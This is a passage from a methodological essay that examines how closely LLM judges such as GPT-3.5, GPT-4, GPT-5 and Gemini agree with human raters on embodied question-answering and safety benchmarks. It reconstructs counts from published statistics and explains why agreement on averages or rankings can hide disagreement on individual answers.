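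GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4V 12.5 points lower than the human raters did on spatial questions and 7.6 points lower on operation questions. These large gaps are also surprising because both types are mostly single-choice, which should make them the easiest to mark. Errors that were equally likely in either direction would largely cancel over many questions, so the 12.5-point gap suggests that GPT-3.5 regularly rejected spatial answers that people accepted. GPT-4V may have described a position in words instead of choosing an option, and the human raters may have been more willing to accept the description. The human raters may also have been too lenient. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the gaps, so we can't tell what caused them.

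We can roughly estimate that there were 52 operation questions, because all six models' scores in that category are fractions of 52 (for example, 67.3% is 35 out of 52 and 82.7% is 43 out of 52). If so, GPT-3.5 accepted 37 of GPT-4V's answers and the human raters accepted 41. The same reasoning suggests that there were 120 temporal questions, and that GPT-3.5 accepted 36 of GPT-4V's answers to them and the human raters accepted 26.

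Averaging the categories hides these differences. Zhang and colleagues combine temporal and spatial questions into one score for "spatio-temporal perception". GPT-3.5 scored 8.3 points above the human raters on temporal questions and 12.5 below them on spatial ones, so its combined score of 41.2% is only about two points below the human raters' 43.3%.

One analysis in the paper depends on much smaller groups of answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4V's plan succeeded for each household task, then used linear regression to see which skills were associated with success. Spatial perception had the largest coefficient, 0.4, followed by object type with 0.14, and they concluded that spatial perception matters most for planning. But with 914 questions across 100 tasks, each task has about nine on average, spread over eight categories. Many of the accuracies in the regression must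 therefore rest on one or two answers, and a single scoring error could change an accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Assuming that these accuracies also came from GPT-3.5, the conclusion depends most on spatial perception, the category in which GPT-3.5 and people disagreed most. Random marking errors usually push a regression coefficient towards zero, so the true coefficient for spatial perception could be higher than 0.4. Errors that depend on the task or on the wording of the answer could push it either way. Even much closer agreement on the average for all spatial questions wouldn't show which way the errors had pushed it.

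### How averages can match when the marks don't

Consider a category with 100 answers. A person accepts 50 of them, and so does the judge, so both report a score of 50%. Suppose that only 25 of the answers are on both lists:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 25 | 25 |
| Person rejects | 25 | 25 |

The person and the judge agree on 50 of the 100 answers. Because each accepts half of the answers, we would expect them to agree on 50% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.

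The same thing could happen in all eight categories of MFE-ETP. If a judge accepted the same percentage of answers as people do in each category but picked them at random, its eight averages would match the human ones exactly and the ICC would be 1, while kappa in every category would be about 0. A developer who used this judge to find a model's mistakes would get a list unrelated to the real mistakes.

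Averages do put some limits on disagreement, which can be calculated by assuming that every answer is either right or wrong and that the human panel gives one agreed mark for each. On the spatial questions, the panel accepted 64.8% of answers and GPT-3.5 accepted 52.3%. They must have disagreed on at least 12.5% of the answers, the difference between the two rates, and could have disagreed on as many as 82.9% if the answers they accepted overlapped as little as possible. For goal questions, where both accepted most answers, the range is 1% to 33%.

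Averaged over all categories with equal weight, these limits show that GPT-3.5 and the human panel agreed on somewhere between 32% and 95% of the answers. An ICC of 0.95 is consistent with any agreement rate in that range.

The true figure is probably well above the lower limit. GPT-3.5 was comparing short answers, many of them plainly right or wrong, and it is hard to see how it could get the averages for eight kinds of question roughly right while misjudging which answers were correct within each. But this inference rests on a guess about how GPT-3.5 works. The reported statistic doesn't distinguish a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers from one that agrees on 65%, a difference that matters for many uses.

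Averaging had a large effect on agreement in real data from another field. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of language-model judges rated 300 samples of behaviour from 25 models for five traits. On individual samples, the ICCs ranged from 0.12 for deference to 0.51 for guardedness, poor to barely moderate by Koo and Li's bands. Agreement was much better after the ratings were averaged for each model. For guardedness, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.78.

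Those averages covered only about 12 samples per model. MFE-ETP's categories seem to contain many more questions, so random errors would cancel more completely. But agreement on deference stayed poor even after averaging by model, perhaps because the judges and the human raters had different ideas of what deference is. The spatial gap in MFE-ETP may be similar, in which case adding questions would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement without reducing it.

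### How well the five people agreed

Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely the five human raters agreed. They also don't explain whether all five scored every answer or divided the work, how the marks were combined into one percentage, or whether the raters could see GPT-3.5's marks while scoring. Without a figure for human agreement, we can't tell whether a gap of 12.5 points is unusual. If two people also differed by 10 points on spatial questions, GPT-3.5's score would be nearly as good as another person's, but the gap would be a serious error if people never differed by more than two.

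Combining five people's scores can make a judge look better than it is, because a judge compared with an average of several people has an easier target than a person compared with one other person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which reanalyses earlier evaluations of judges, corrects for this by leaving out one human rater at a time and measuring how well that person agrees with the median of the others. It then compares this human baseline with the judge's agreement with the pooled human score. On summaries of computer code, the agreement between the judge GPT-4-turbo and the pooled score was significantly below the human baseline on every criterion.

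The expert scores in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* allow a rough version of the same comparison. The average of the three experts had a reliability of 0.929. If the experts were about equally reliable, this implies an ICC of about 0.81 between any two of them, and about 0.87 between a fourth expert and the average of the first three. GPT-5.6-sol, the model used as the judge, had an ICC of 0.747 with that average, so it was a useful scorer but not quite as good as a fourth expert. It also scored answers three points too high on average and tended to miss certain faults, such as a repair plan that left out a physical condition needed to carry it out. The averages published for MFE-ETP are not enough to make the same calculation for GPT-3.5.

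### The missing scoring prompt

Zhang and colleagues print examples of the prompts they gave to the tested models, but not the prompt they gave to GPT-3.5. It isn't on the project's website or in either version of the paper, from July 2024 and October, which report the same validation. The October revision still describes the code and data as "slated for release". *What can VLMs Do for Zero-shot Embodied Task Planning?*, an earlier workshop paper, calls the benchmark ETP-Bench. Its abstract reports the 19% success rate in planning and doesn't mention a judge.

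The scoring prompt matters because even short answers can be partly right. In one example, the reference lists a cup, a fruit bowl, a book and a radio on a table, and GPT-4V named all four but added a candle. In another, GPT-4V described a screwdriver as grabbable and sliceable, when the reference was only "grabbable". Zhang and colleagues present both as failures. A scoring prompt might rule out credit for such answers, allow partial credit, or leave the decision to GPT-3.5. If the human raters followed a different rule, the two sets of scores would differ even if GPT-3.5 had followed its instructions.

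Publishing the prompt would let others repeat the scoring with a newer judge. The individual human and GPT-3.5 marks would be even more useful, because anyone could use them to count how often the two agreed on the same answer.

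## Agreement on individual answers

The scores behind the 0.95 for GPT-3.5 aren't public, but other teams have compared a judge with people one answer at a time. OpenEQA's study is the best documented. Majumdar and colleagues drew 300 questions at random and took 100 answers from each of three sources: GPT-4V, which saw frames from the video tour; LLaMA-2, a text-only model that had to guess; and people who had watched the tour. Four raters scored all 300 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, following instructions much like the judge's.

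The judge, GPT-4, put the answers in nearly the same order as the raters did. The Spearman correlation was 0.909, with an interval from 0.883 to 0.928 calculated from 9,999 random resamples of the data. In the supplement, each rater's correlation with the other raters ranged from 0.91 to 0.93, and with GPT-4 from 0.90 to 0.94, so GPT-4 agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another. The comparison is fair to the raters because GPT-4 had to match one person's marks at a time, not an average.

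Mixing answers from different sources raises the correlation somewhat. On the benchmark as a whole, LLaMA-2 scored 28.3%, GPT-4V 49.6% and people 86.8%. If every mark were either 1 or 5, a judge that ranked answers only by their source, with people first, GPT-4V second and LLaMA-2 last, would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.48 with the human marks. But this can't explain most of the agreement, because GPT-4 still reached a correlation of 0.88 on 100 answers from GPT-4V alone.

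A Spearman correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4 marked as generously as the human raters. The paper doesn't give the average mark from either, although this would take one line and would show whether the raters would also have put GPT-4V at about 50%. The 37-point gap between GPT-4V and human performance probably doesn't come from the judge, which would have to treat the two very differently to create it. A gap of three or four points between two models could come from a much smaller difference in marking.

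### Other judges and other prompts

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 agreed with human raters less closely than GPT-4 did. On the same 100 answers from GPT-4V, GPT-3.5's marks correlated with the human ones at 0.61 and LLaMA-2's at 0.63, according to the table in the supplement. (The text beside the table gives 0.66 and 0.68, but these are the two models' correlations with GPT-4.) The 95% interval around 0.61 is roughly 0.47 to 0.72, well below the interval around GPT-4's 0.88. Majumdar and colleagues therefore recommend using only GPT-4, but expect later models to agree with people more closely.

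They also used 500 answers from GPT-4V to test whether the prompt's wording matters. Calling the judge an "AI assistant", a "Score Master" or a professional evaluator made little difference, with correlations of 0.96 or 0.97 between the resulting marks. Changing the definition of a 5 also made little difference (0.95 to 0.98), whether it went from a perfect match to an answer that contains the correct one or to one that a reasonable person or professional might give. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0.01 to 0.3 gave correlations of 0.97 or 0.98.

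All of these tests compare GPT-4 with itself. They show that its marks are repeatable, and that rewording the prompt changes the order of the answers less than replacing one human rater with another. They can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4 makes under every wording, and they could miss a change in how leniently it marks. For example, if the reference is "Two microwaves" and a model answers "two microwaves and a toaster", the answer contains the correct one but doesn't match it perfectly. A prompt that requires only that the correct answer be present could raise many marks, and so the LLM-Match percentage, while barely changing the order.

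### Why GPT-3.5 gets 0.61 in one study and 0.95 in another

GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4V's answers in both OpenEQA and MFE-ETP. Its agreement with human raters was only 0.61 in OpenEQA, which advised against using it as a judge, but 0.95 in MFE-ETP, which used it for most of the scoring.

The choice of statistic explains very little of this. The Spearman correlation for MFE-ETP's eight pairs of category averages is 0.93, only slightly below the intraclass correlation of 0.95. The two rankings differ only in the middle, where GPT-3.5 put spatial questions below questions on object properties and relevant objects, and people put them above.

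The unit of analysis could explain the whole gap between the answer-level correlation of 0.61 and the ICC of 0.95 on averages. A judge that accepted answers at random, but at the same rate as people, would typically have an ICC of about 0.98 on the eight averages if each category had 114 questions, which is about the average number. That is higher than GPT-3.5's ICC, yet the judge's marks on individual answers would correlate at only about 0.17 with the human marks.

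The question format probably matters too, but we can't say how much. MFE-ETP's answers mostly name an option, an order or an object, so a judge only has to decide whether they are right. OpenEQA's answers are free text, scored on a scale whose middle marks are undefined, so GPT-3.5 could agree with a person that "microwave" is partly correct and still give it a 2 where the person gives a 4. GPT-3.5 may well have done better than 0.61 on MFE-ETP's individual answers, but we can't use 0.95 to estimate how much better.

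### Later checks on the same scale

*CityEQA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the task outdoors. An agent, such as a drone, explores a simulated city to answer questions about details such as the colour of the car next to the red car. GPT-4 marks the answers from 1 to 5 using a prompt adapted from OpenEQA's, which gives "Starbuks" a 4 when the correct answer is "Starbucks". To check GPT-4's marks, two people marked 100 answers from the team's agent and four kinds of baseline, including human players. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.85 (p = 0.002).

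Those two numbers don't fit a sample of 100. The usual test converts a correlation r from n points into

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²)).

For r = 0.85 and n = 100, t is about 16 and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁵. For n = 10, t is 4.6 and the p-value is 0.0018, which rounds to the published figure. The p-value would be 0.004 for n = 9 and 0.0009 for n = 11.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain what the points are. If each of the two raters had one average for the agent and one for each of the four kinds of baseline, there would be ten averages. The 0.85 would then describe agreement on averages, like MFE-ETP's 0.95, and its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.96. With 100 separate answers, the interval would be about 0.78 to 0.90. The p-value could also come from a permutation test on separate answers, which shuffles one set of marks many times and counts how often chance produces a correlation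 as high as the real one. With 499 shuffles, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.002, however strong the correlation. The individual marks would show whether the 0.85 describes averages or separate answers.

The paper also doesn't report how well its two raters agreed with each other, so we can't compare the 0.85 with human agreement. Its main result, that the agent reaches 60.7% of human accuracy, depends on the scores themselves and not just their order, because it is the agent's average mark of 3.00 divided by the human average of 4.94. Under OpenEQA's formula, which gives no credit for a mark of 1, the same averages become 50% and 98.5%, and the agent reaches about 51% of human accuracy.

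*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats the OpenEQA study more closely. Its benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs OpenEQA's 1,636 questions with 1,636 that a robot should decline to answer, such as what is on the white cabinet when there are several white cabinets. GPT-4o scores ordinary answers using OpenEQA's prompt. Four raters marked 300 answers without knowing their source. GPT-4o, people and each of three smaller models supplied 60 answers.

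GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.89, and the main text gives a Pearson correlation of 0.88. The raters' correlations with one another ranged from 0.89 to 0.92, and each rater's correlation with GPT-4o was 0.91 or 0.92, so the judge again agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. The overall figure of 0.89 is lower than the figure for any single rater, which is odd because averaging four people's marks normally makes them more reliable and raises the correlation. Pooling the four raters' marks without averaging them could produce this result if some raters were more generous than others.

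Three other judges agreed less closely with people on these answers, with 0.80 for Qwen3-14B, 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.68 for Qwen2.5. All three are newer than GPT-4o, so a judge's release date is a poor guide to how well it agrees with people. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because 60 of the answers were its own, and Wu and colleagues don't report its agreement on those separately.

GPT-4o also decides whether a model has declined to answer. It agreed with human labels 92% of the time. When it classed a response as a refusal, people agreed in 95% of cases, but it missed 15% of the refusals that people found. These figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83. The misses make models appear to decline less often than they do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, declined 42.8% of the questions it should have, by GPT-4o's count. If GPT-4o missed 15% of its refusals, the true figure would be about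 50%, still far below the 91.2% for people. This much error doesn't change the benchmark's main finding, but it could change the result of a close comparison between two models.

### Longer answers and one pooled coefficient

Most OpenEQA answers are a few words long, but CFG-Bench, the benchmark from *Beyond Description* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), requires explanations. A model watches a video of someone doing a physical task and answers questions such as why the person gripped an object in a certain way or how well they did the job. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, gives each free-form answer one score from 0 to 10 for correctness and another for detail.

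The human check is the largest of any study here. Six experts used the judge's criteria to score 4,200 answers, which came from 21 models answering 25 questions from each of eight tasks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 for correctness and 0.75 for detail. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.67 as high agreement, but Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80 and accepted 0.667 only for tentative conclusions.

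Whether these alphas measure DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the experts depends on how the team calculated them, which the paper doesn't explain. If the team pooled the scores of the six experts and DeepSeek-R1, only 6 of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge. The paper gives no alpha for the experts alone, but in a separate study of the benchmark's annotations, three annotators reached 0.82 for correctness and 0.84 for detail. If the six experts had also reached 0.82, a pooled alpha of 0.74 would mean that the average agreement between DeepSeek-R1 and an expert was only about 0.54. If the team instead compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average of the experts' scores, 0.74 does measure the judge's agreement with them, though an average is easier to agree with than a single expert.

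A scoring rule probably also affects alpha. In two of the eight tasks, the question contains a false premise, and a model that doesn't notice it gets zero for both correctness and detail. Between 36% and 43% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B got these zeros. So many zeros increase the spread of the scores, which raises alpha when the judge and the experts agree on which answers missed the false premise and lowers it sharply when they don't. Calculating alpha separately for these two tasks and for the other six would show which effect was larger and how well DeepSeek-R1 handles tasks without a false premise.

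### Marking answers right or wrong

Wasi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject the free-form answers in SPATIALAB, with no intermediate scores, and compared its decisions with those of three people who read the same question, reference and answer. Gemini agreed with the raters' majority vote on 88.0% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.738. Its kappas with the individual raters were 0.681, 0.738 and 0.795. Agreement among the three people was 0.774 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. By this measure, Gemini agreed with the raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

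Agreement varied a great deal between categories, from a kappa of 1.000 on 3D geometry to 0.500 on orientation and 0.417 on size and scale. Wasi and colleagues attribute the low values to the difficulty and subjectivity of those questions. But the samples may simply be too small to tell. The paper gives the total as 240 answers, balanced across six categories, and no whole number of agreements out of 240 gives 88.0%. The published kappas and percentages all fit a sample of 100, with 21 answers on orientation and only 14 on size and scale. (A multiple of 100 with the same proportions would fit equally well.)

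The same reconstruction shows something that the kappas hide:

| Rater | Answers accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 |
| Person 1 | 39 |
| Person 2 | 42 |
| Person 3 | 34 |
| Majority of the three people | 39 |

Gemini was stricter than every human rater. It disagreed with the majority on 12 answers, and in 10 of those it rejected an answer that the majority accepted. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On orientation, Gemini accepted 3 of the 21 answers, while the human raters each accepted between 6 and 8.

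The prompt may be responsible, because it first describes the judge as "a strict evaluator". An eight-point difference matters for a benchmark that reports percentages. If Gemini was equally strict with people's free-form answers, its strictness caused some of the fall in human accuracy from 87.6% with answer options to 64.9% without them.

Cui and colleagues report the error rates as well as kappa. In EmbodiSafety, a judge decides whether a robot has identified a hazard and proposed a safe response. Two experts independently scored 300 responses to single images and 100 to image sequences, then settled their few disagreements. All 400 responses had already passed an automatic check that the robot chose the right kind of action, such as refusing or asking for clarification. This restriction is reasonable because only such responses reach the judge in normal use.

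GPT-5 agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.873 on single images and 0.860 on sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.826 and 0.820, and Qwen3.8-Flash was last of the five candidates with 0.706 and 0.700. GPT-5 passed 4.5% of the single-image responses that the experts had failed and 5.9% of the sequence responses they had failed, which are its false-positive rates.

| | Experts passed | GPT-5 wrongly failed | Experts failed | GPT-5 wrongly passed |
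|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 144 | 12 | 156 | 7 |
| Sequences | 49 | 4 | 51 | 3 |

The errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so GPT-5 passed 46.3% of responses on single images overall, close to the experts' 48.0%. Its percentages are therefore more reliable than Gemini's were in SPATIALAB. But in a safety test, wrongly passing a response is more serious than wrongly failing one, because it hides an unsafe response rather than making the robot look a little worse than it is.

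The experts agreed on 99% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.980 on both sets. On single images, they disagreed 3 times, and GPT-5 differed from their final verdict 19 times. GPT-5 is a fairly accurate judge, but replacing an expert with it would introduce several times as many disagreements. Its figures may also be slightly too high, because the team chose it as the best of five candidates using the same responses they used to calculate its kappa.

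### Borrowing another benchmark's validation

Even a benchmark related to OpenEQA may differ from it too much to save time by relying on its human checks. *NoisyEQA* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses open-ended questions, as OpenEQA does, but each of its 500 questions contains a mistake, such as asking about the colour of a bed near the television when the object is a sofa. A good answer points out the mistake and corrects it before giving the colour.

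Evidence from OpenEQA applies to a new judge only if that judge makes the same kind of decision about similar answers. Both OpenEQA and NoisyEQA use marks from 1 to 5, but OpenEQA's marks measure how closely an answer matches the reference, while NoisyEQA's depend on whether the model noticed the mistake in the question, corrected it, and was accurate in the rest of its answer. Raters in OpenEQA's study did not use NoisyEQA's scale. They also saw no questions of this kind, because the team had already removed every question that a checker found ambiguous or unanswerable.

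The judge also has to be the same model, or one that someone has compared with it. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.61 with the same answers and prompt. And the new benchmark has to use the scores in a way the original study tested. OpenEQA's correlation of 0.909 supports ranking answers from good to bad, but not claiming that a model corrected an exact percentage of mistaken questions.

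The most relevant evidence for NoisyEQA comes from later work. False premises are one of the five question types in AbstainEQA, where GPT-4o recognised refusals with 92% accuracy, and account for two of the eight free-form tasks in CFG-Bench. It is therefore plausible that a strong judge can mark answers to false-premise questions well. But neither study reports agreement on these questions separately, and recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a correction is right. CityEQA and AbstainEQA both used OpenEQA's prompt with small changes and still ran their own human checks, on 100 and 300 answers respectively.

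### Comparing the studies

Ranking the six teams' chosen judges by their coefficients, from OpenEQA's GPT-4 at 0.909 down to SPATIALAB's Gemini at 0.738, would mean very little. Kappa and alpha fall when a judge is more or less generous than the human raters, but Spearman's correlation ignores that difference. Some calculations compare the judge with a single human rater, and others with a majority vote or an agreed verdict. The sampled answers also differ. OpenEQA's range from blind guesses to human answers, while EmbodiSafety's are all responses that had passed an earlier check.

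A judge's kappa depends on the mix of good and bad responses as well as on its error rates. The experts in EmbodiSafety passed about half of the responses to single images, which is the most favourable mix for kappa. If robots improved until 90% of the responses deserved to pass, and GPT-5 still wrongly failed 8.3% of good responses and wrongly passed 4.5% of bad ones, its kappa would drop from 0.873 to 0.66, below Gemini's in SPATIALAB.

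It is more useful to compare each model's agreement with human raters to the agreement among the raters in the same study. GPT-4 in OpenEQA and GPT-4o in AbstainEQA agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Gemini came close to this in SPATIALAB. GPT-5 in EmbodiSafety had a higher kappa than Gemini but fell further short of the agreement among human experts, because the experts hardly ever disagreed. CityEQA has no human figure for comparison, and CFG-Bench has only one from a different exercise.

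None of these six studies reports an intraclass correlation (ICC), so their results can't be compared directly with MFE-ETP's 0.95, which is for GPT-3.5 on category averages. For right-or-wrong marks, however, kappa is almost identical to the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater. The reconstructed counts give an ICC of 0.74 for Gemini in SPATIALAB and 0.87 for GPT-5 on EmbodiSafety's single images. Both are lower than 0.95, as is the 0.747 for GPT-5.6-sol in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*.

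| Study | Judge | Answers checked | Human raters | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues (OpenEQA) | GPT-4 | 300 | 4 | Spearman 0.909 | Spearman 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Majumdar and colleagues (OpenEQA) | GPT-3.5 | 100, all from GPT-4V | 4 | Spearman 0.61 | Not reported for these answers |
| Zhao and colleagues (CityEQA) | GPT-4 | 100, but the p-value fits 10 points | 2 | Spearman 0.85 | Not reported |
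| Wu and colleagues (AbstainEQA) | GPT-4o | 300 | 4 | Spearman 0.89 | Spearman 0.89 to 0.92 |
| Liu and colleagues (CFG-Bench) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4,200 | 6 | Alpha 0.74 (correctness), 0.75 (detail) | Alpha 0.82 and 0.84, from a separate study |
| Wasi and colleagues (SPATIALAB) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 240 stated, but the figures fit 100 | 3 | Kappa 0.738 | Fleiss' kappa 0.774 |
| Cui and colleagues (EmbodiSafety) | GPT-5 | 300 single images, 100 sequences | 2 | Kappa 0.873 and 0.860 | Kappa 0.980 and 0.980 |

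## Agreement on which model is better

Benchmarks exist mainly to compare models, so a judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful if it ranks the models in the same order as people would. But even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers may put the worse of two models first if its mistakes favor that model.

### How a judge can reverse two models

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and treat the human verdict as the truth. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, s the share of its correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

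observed score = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Model A is right 50% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones, so A scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 55%. Model B is right 54% of the time, but the judge accepts only 90% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones, so B scores 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.05 = 50.9%. The judge therefore scores A about four points above B, even though B is more accurate.

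The judge is reasonably good by the usual measures. It agrees with human raters on 90% of A's answers and 92% of B's, with Cohen's kappas of 0.80 and 0.85. Both kappas are higher than the 0.738 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in SPATIALAB.

If the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate s for both models, and wrong answers at the same rate f, it ranks the models correctly, apart from chance, as long as s is greater than f. A model with true accuracy p has an expected score of f + p × (s − f), which rises with p. The gap between the models shrinks by a factor of s − f, so with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true lead of 10 points becomes 8.

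When the rates differ, B's observed lead over A is

(s_A − f_A)(p_B − p_A) + p_B(s_B − s_A) + (1 − p_B)(f_B − f_A).

The first term is B's real lead after shrinking, 3.2 points here. The other two terms are the points B loses because the judge marks it more strictly: 2.7 for correct answers that the judge rejected and 4.6 for wrong answers that it would have accepted from A. Unequal treatment of this size would hardly matter between models 30 points apart, but it can decide the order of models that are close. A single kappa computed over all the models' answers can't reveal it.

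### A judge that put the best system last

Something like this happened in an early test on ordinary factual questions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had five systems answer 3,020 questions that people had typed into Google. Four of the systems were chatbots or language models, and the fifth, DPR + FiD, was an older system that retrieves passages and gives a very short answer. The researchers marked every answer themselves, then gave GPT-3.5 each question with a list of accepted answers and had it decide whether the system's answer was correct.

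| System | Correct according to people (%) | Score from GPT-3.5 (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 (1st) | 54.1 (5th) | 64.8 | 12 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 (2nd) | 66.2 (2nd) | 79.9 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 (3rd) | 63.0 (3rd) | 81.0 | 14 |
| DPR + FiD | 68.9 (4th) | 67.3 (1st) | 94.2 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 (5th) | 58.8 (4th) | 82.7 | 13 |

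The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its other figures. The paper also prints two conflicting sets of human scores. The table uses the set that reproduces GPT-3.5's scores when put into the equation above. The other set doesn't reproduce them, and it ranks ChatGPT-4 first, Bing Chat second, GPT-3.5 third, DPR + FiD fourth and ChatGPT-3.5 fifth. With either set, human raters place Bing Chat in the top two and GPT-3.5 places it last, and the Spearman correlation between the human and GPT-3.5 rankings is slightly negative (−0.3 or −0.2).

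The judge accepted wrong answers at fairly similar rates, but it rejected about a third of Bing Chat's correct answers and only 6% of DPR + FiD's. Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers. When asked where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, DPR + FiD answered "Tulsa, Oklahoma", while Bing Chat gave the same place and added the decade and the part of town. The team had already removed Bing Chat's source references and its closing offers of further help. On a second set of 1,938 trivia questions, GPT-3.5 moved Bing Chat from second place to fourth but ranked the other four systems in the same order as the human raters.

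String matching, which checks whether the text contains an accepted answer and can't recognise a paraphrase, ranked the five systems on the Google questions better than GPT-3.5 did. It swapped only ChatGPT-3.5 and DPR + FiD, for a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Yet the two methods were about equally accurate on individual answers, averaging 84% for string matching and 82% for GPT-3.5. String matching rejected many correct answers, but at similar rates for all the systems, accepting between 76% and 85% of each system's correct answers.

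Human marking also has a weakness here, because one person marked three of the systems, another marked ChatGPT-4 and a third marked Bing Chat. The 1.1-point gap between the top two could therefore reflect different marking standards. But when a second person marked 500 answers from each system, they accepted 95% to 98% of each system's correct answers, so differences between annotators can't explain a 26-point drop for Bing Chat.

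GPT-3.5 judged long answers better when it reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Based on the published accuracy figures, Bing Chat's score would rise from 54% to about 72% and ChatGPT-4's from 66% to about 80%, while DPR + FiD's would barely change. The judge would still rank Bing Chat too low.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date as a judge, but embodied models still differ in how much they write. One may answer "two microwaves" while another describes the shelf they are on. A judge that handles short answers better will favour the first model. This may also be why GPT-3.5 rated MiniCPM so far above GPT-4V on MFE-ETP's spatial questions.

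### Why totals agree better than single answers

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, had a much better result. It used questions about local knowledge, such as which metro line in Prague is the oldest, collected from native speakers in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Some questions were about photographs. Five models answered the text questions and five answered the photograph questions, in the local language and in English. Llama 4 Scout answered both kinds. Two people marked each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which was given the question, the reference and the answer but no image.

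On single answers to text questions, the judge's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.79 on average, ranging from 0.67 for questions about Ukraine in English to 0.89 for questions about Czechia in Czech. When Libovický and colleagues ranked the five models by total score, the average Spearman correlation between the judge's rankings and the human ones was 0.95. For photograph questions, the correlations were 0.81 on single answers and 1.00 on total scores.

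The true figure for text totals may be higher than 0.95, which is the average of six correlations. Five of them are 1.0, and the sixth, for English questions about Ukraine, is 0.7. The 0.7 comes from the paper's detailed results, which list the same automatic scores for Ukraine as for Czechia, evidently by mistake. Another table in the paper gives separate scores for Ukraine, and these put the five models in exactly the same order as the human scores.

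Averaging raises the correlation because random errors cancel while the differences between models remain. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. With models like these five, the correlation between its verdicts and people's would be about 0.79 on single answers, the same as in the study. Over 530 questions, the number people marked in Czech, its random mistakes would move a model's total by about 1.3 points. The human totals ranged from 23.0% to 58.7%, so the correlation on totals would be about 0.99.

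The wide range of the totals makes this an easy test. chrF, which counts the short strings of characters that an answer shares with the reference, correlated with human verdicts at 0.59 on individual text answers but at 0.87 on totals. The rank correlation is also coarse with five models, because swapping two neighbouring models lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9 whether their totals differ by one point or fifteen.

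More questions don't help if the judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. Wang and colleagues had 3,020 answers from each system, nearly six times as many, and GPT-3.5 still ranked the systems badly. The Llama judge did well in Czech because it treated the models alike, accepting between 91% and 95% of each one's correct answers and between 3% and 5% of its wrong ones. For the same questions in English, it accepted between 77% and 92% of correct answers and between 7% and 23% of wrong ones. It still ranked the models in the right order, but differences that large could have reversed the order of two models with similar accuracy.

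Human checks in embodied question answering have hardly tested whether automatic scores rank models as people do. OpenEQA's raters marked answers from a text-only model, GPT-4V and people, whose scores on the full benchmark are at least 20 points apart, and MFE-ETP's raters marked only GPT-4V's answers. CFG-Bench has more suitable data, since six experts scored 200 answers from each of 21 models. Ranking the models by the experts' scores could show directly whether DeepSeek-R1 puts them in the same order, but the paper reports only overall agreement.

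### Replacing one judge with another

Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek-R1's ranking of the models in CFG-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4's, using the same prompts. The Spearman correlation was 0.92, which for about 20 models means that a model's rank typically differed by about two places.

How much the changes in rank matter depends on where they occurred. Gemini 3 Pro leads on open-ended questions with 5.67 out of 10, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5.40. Further down, six models score between 4.03 and 4.13, including GPT-5 and two models with only two or three billion parameters. Small differences between judges could put these six in almost any order, so GPT-5's exact position isn't very informative. The correlation of 0.92 doesn't show whether the changes were in this group or at the top.

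In EmbodiSafety, Cui and colleagues rescored five models using Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as judges in place of GPT-5. The scores changed by about one point on average and by 1.5 at most, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the other four under all three judges. This suggests that the larger gaps don't depend on the choice of judge, such as the one on single images between Claude Opus 5.5 (56.1%) and Qwen3.5-4B (37.3%), the best open model that the team hadn't trained further. But the 0.3-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same images is too small to rely on, since changing the judge moved scores by up to 1.5 points.

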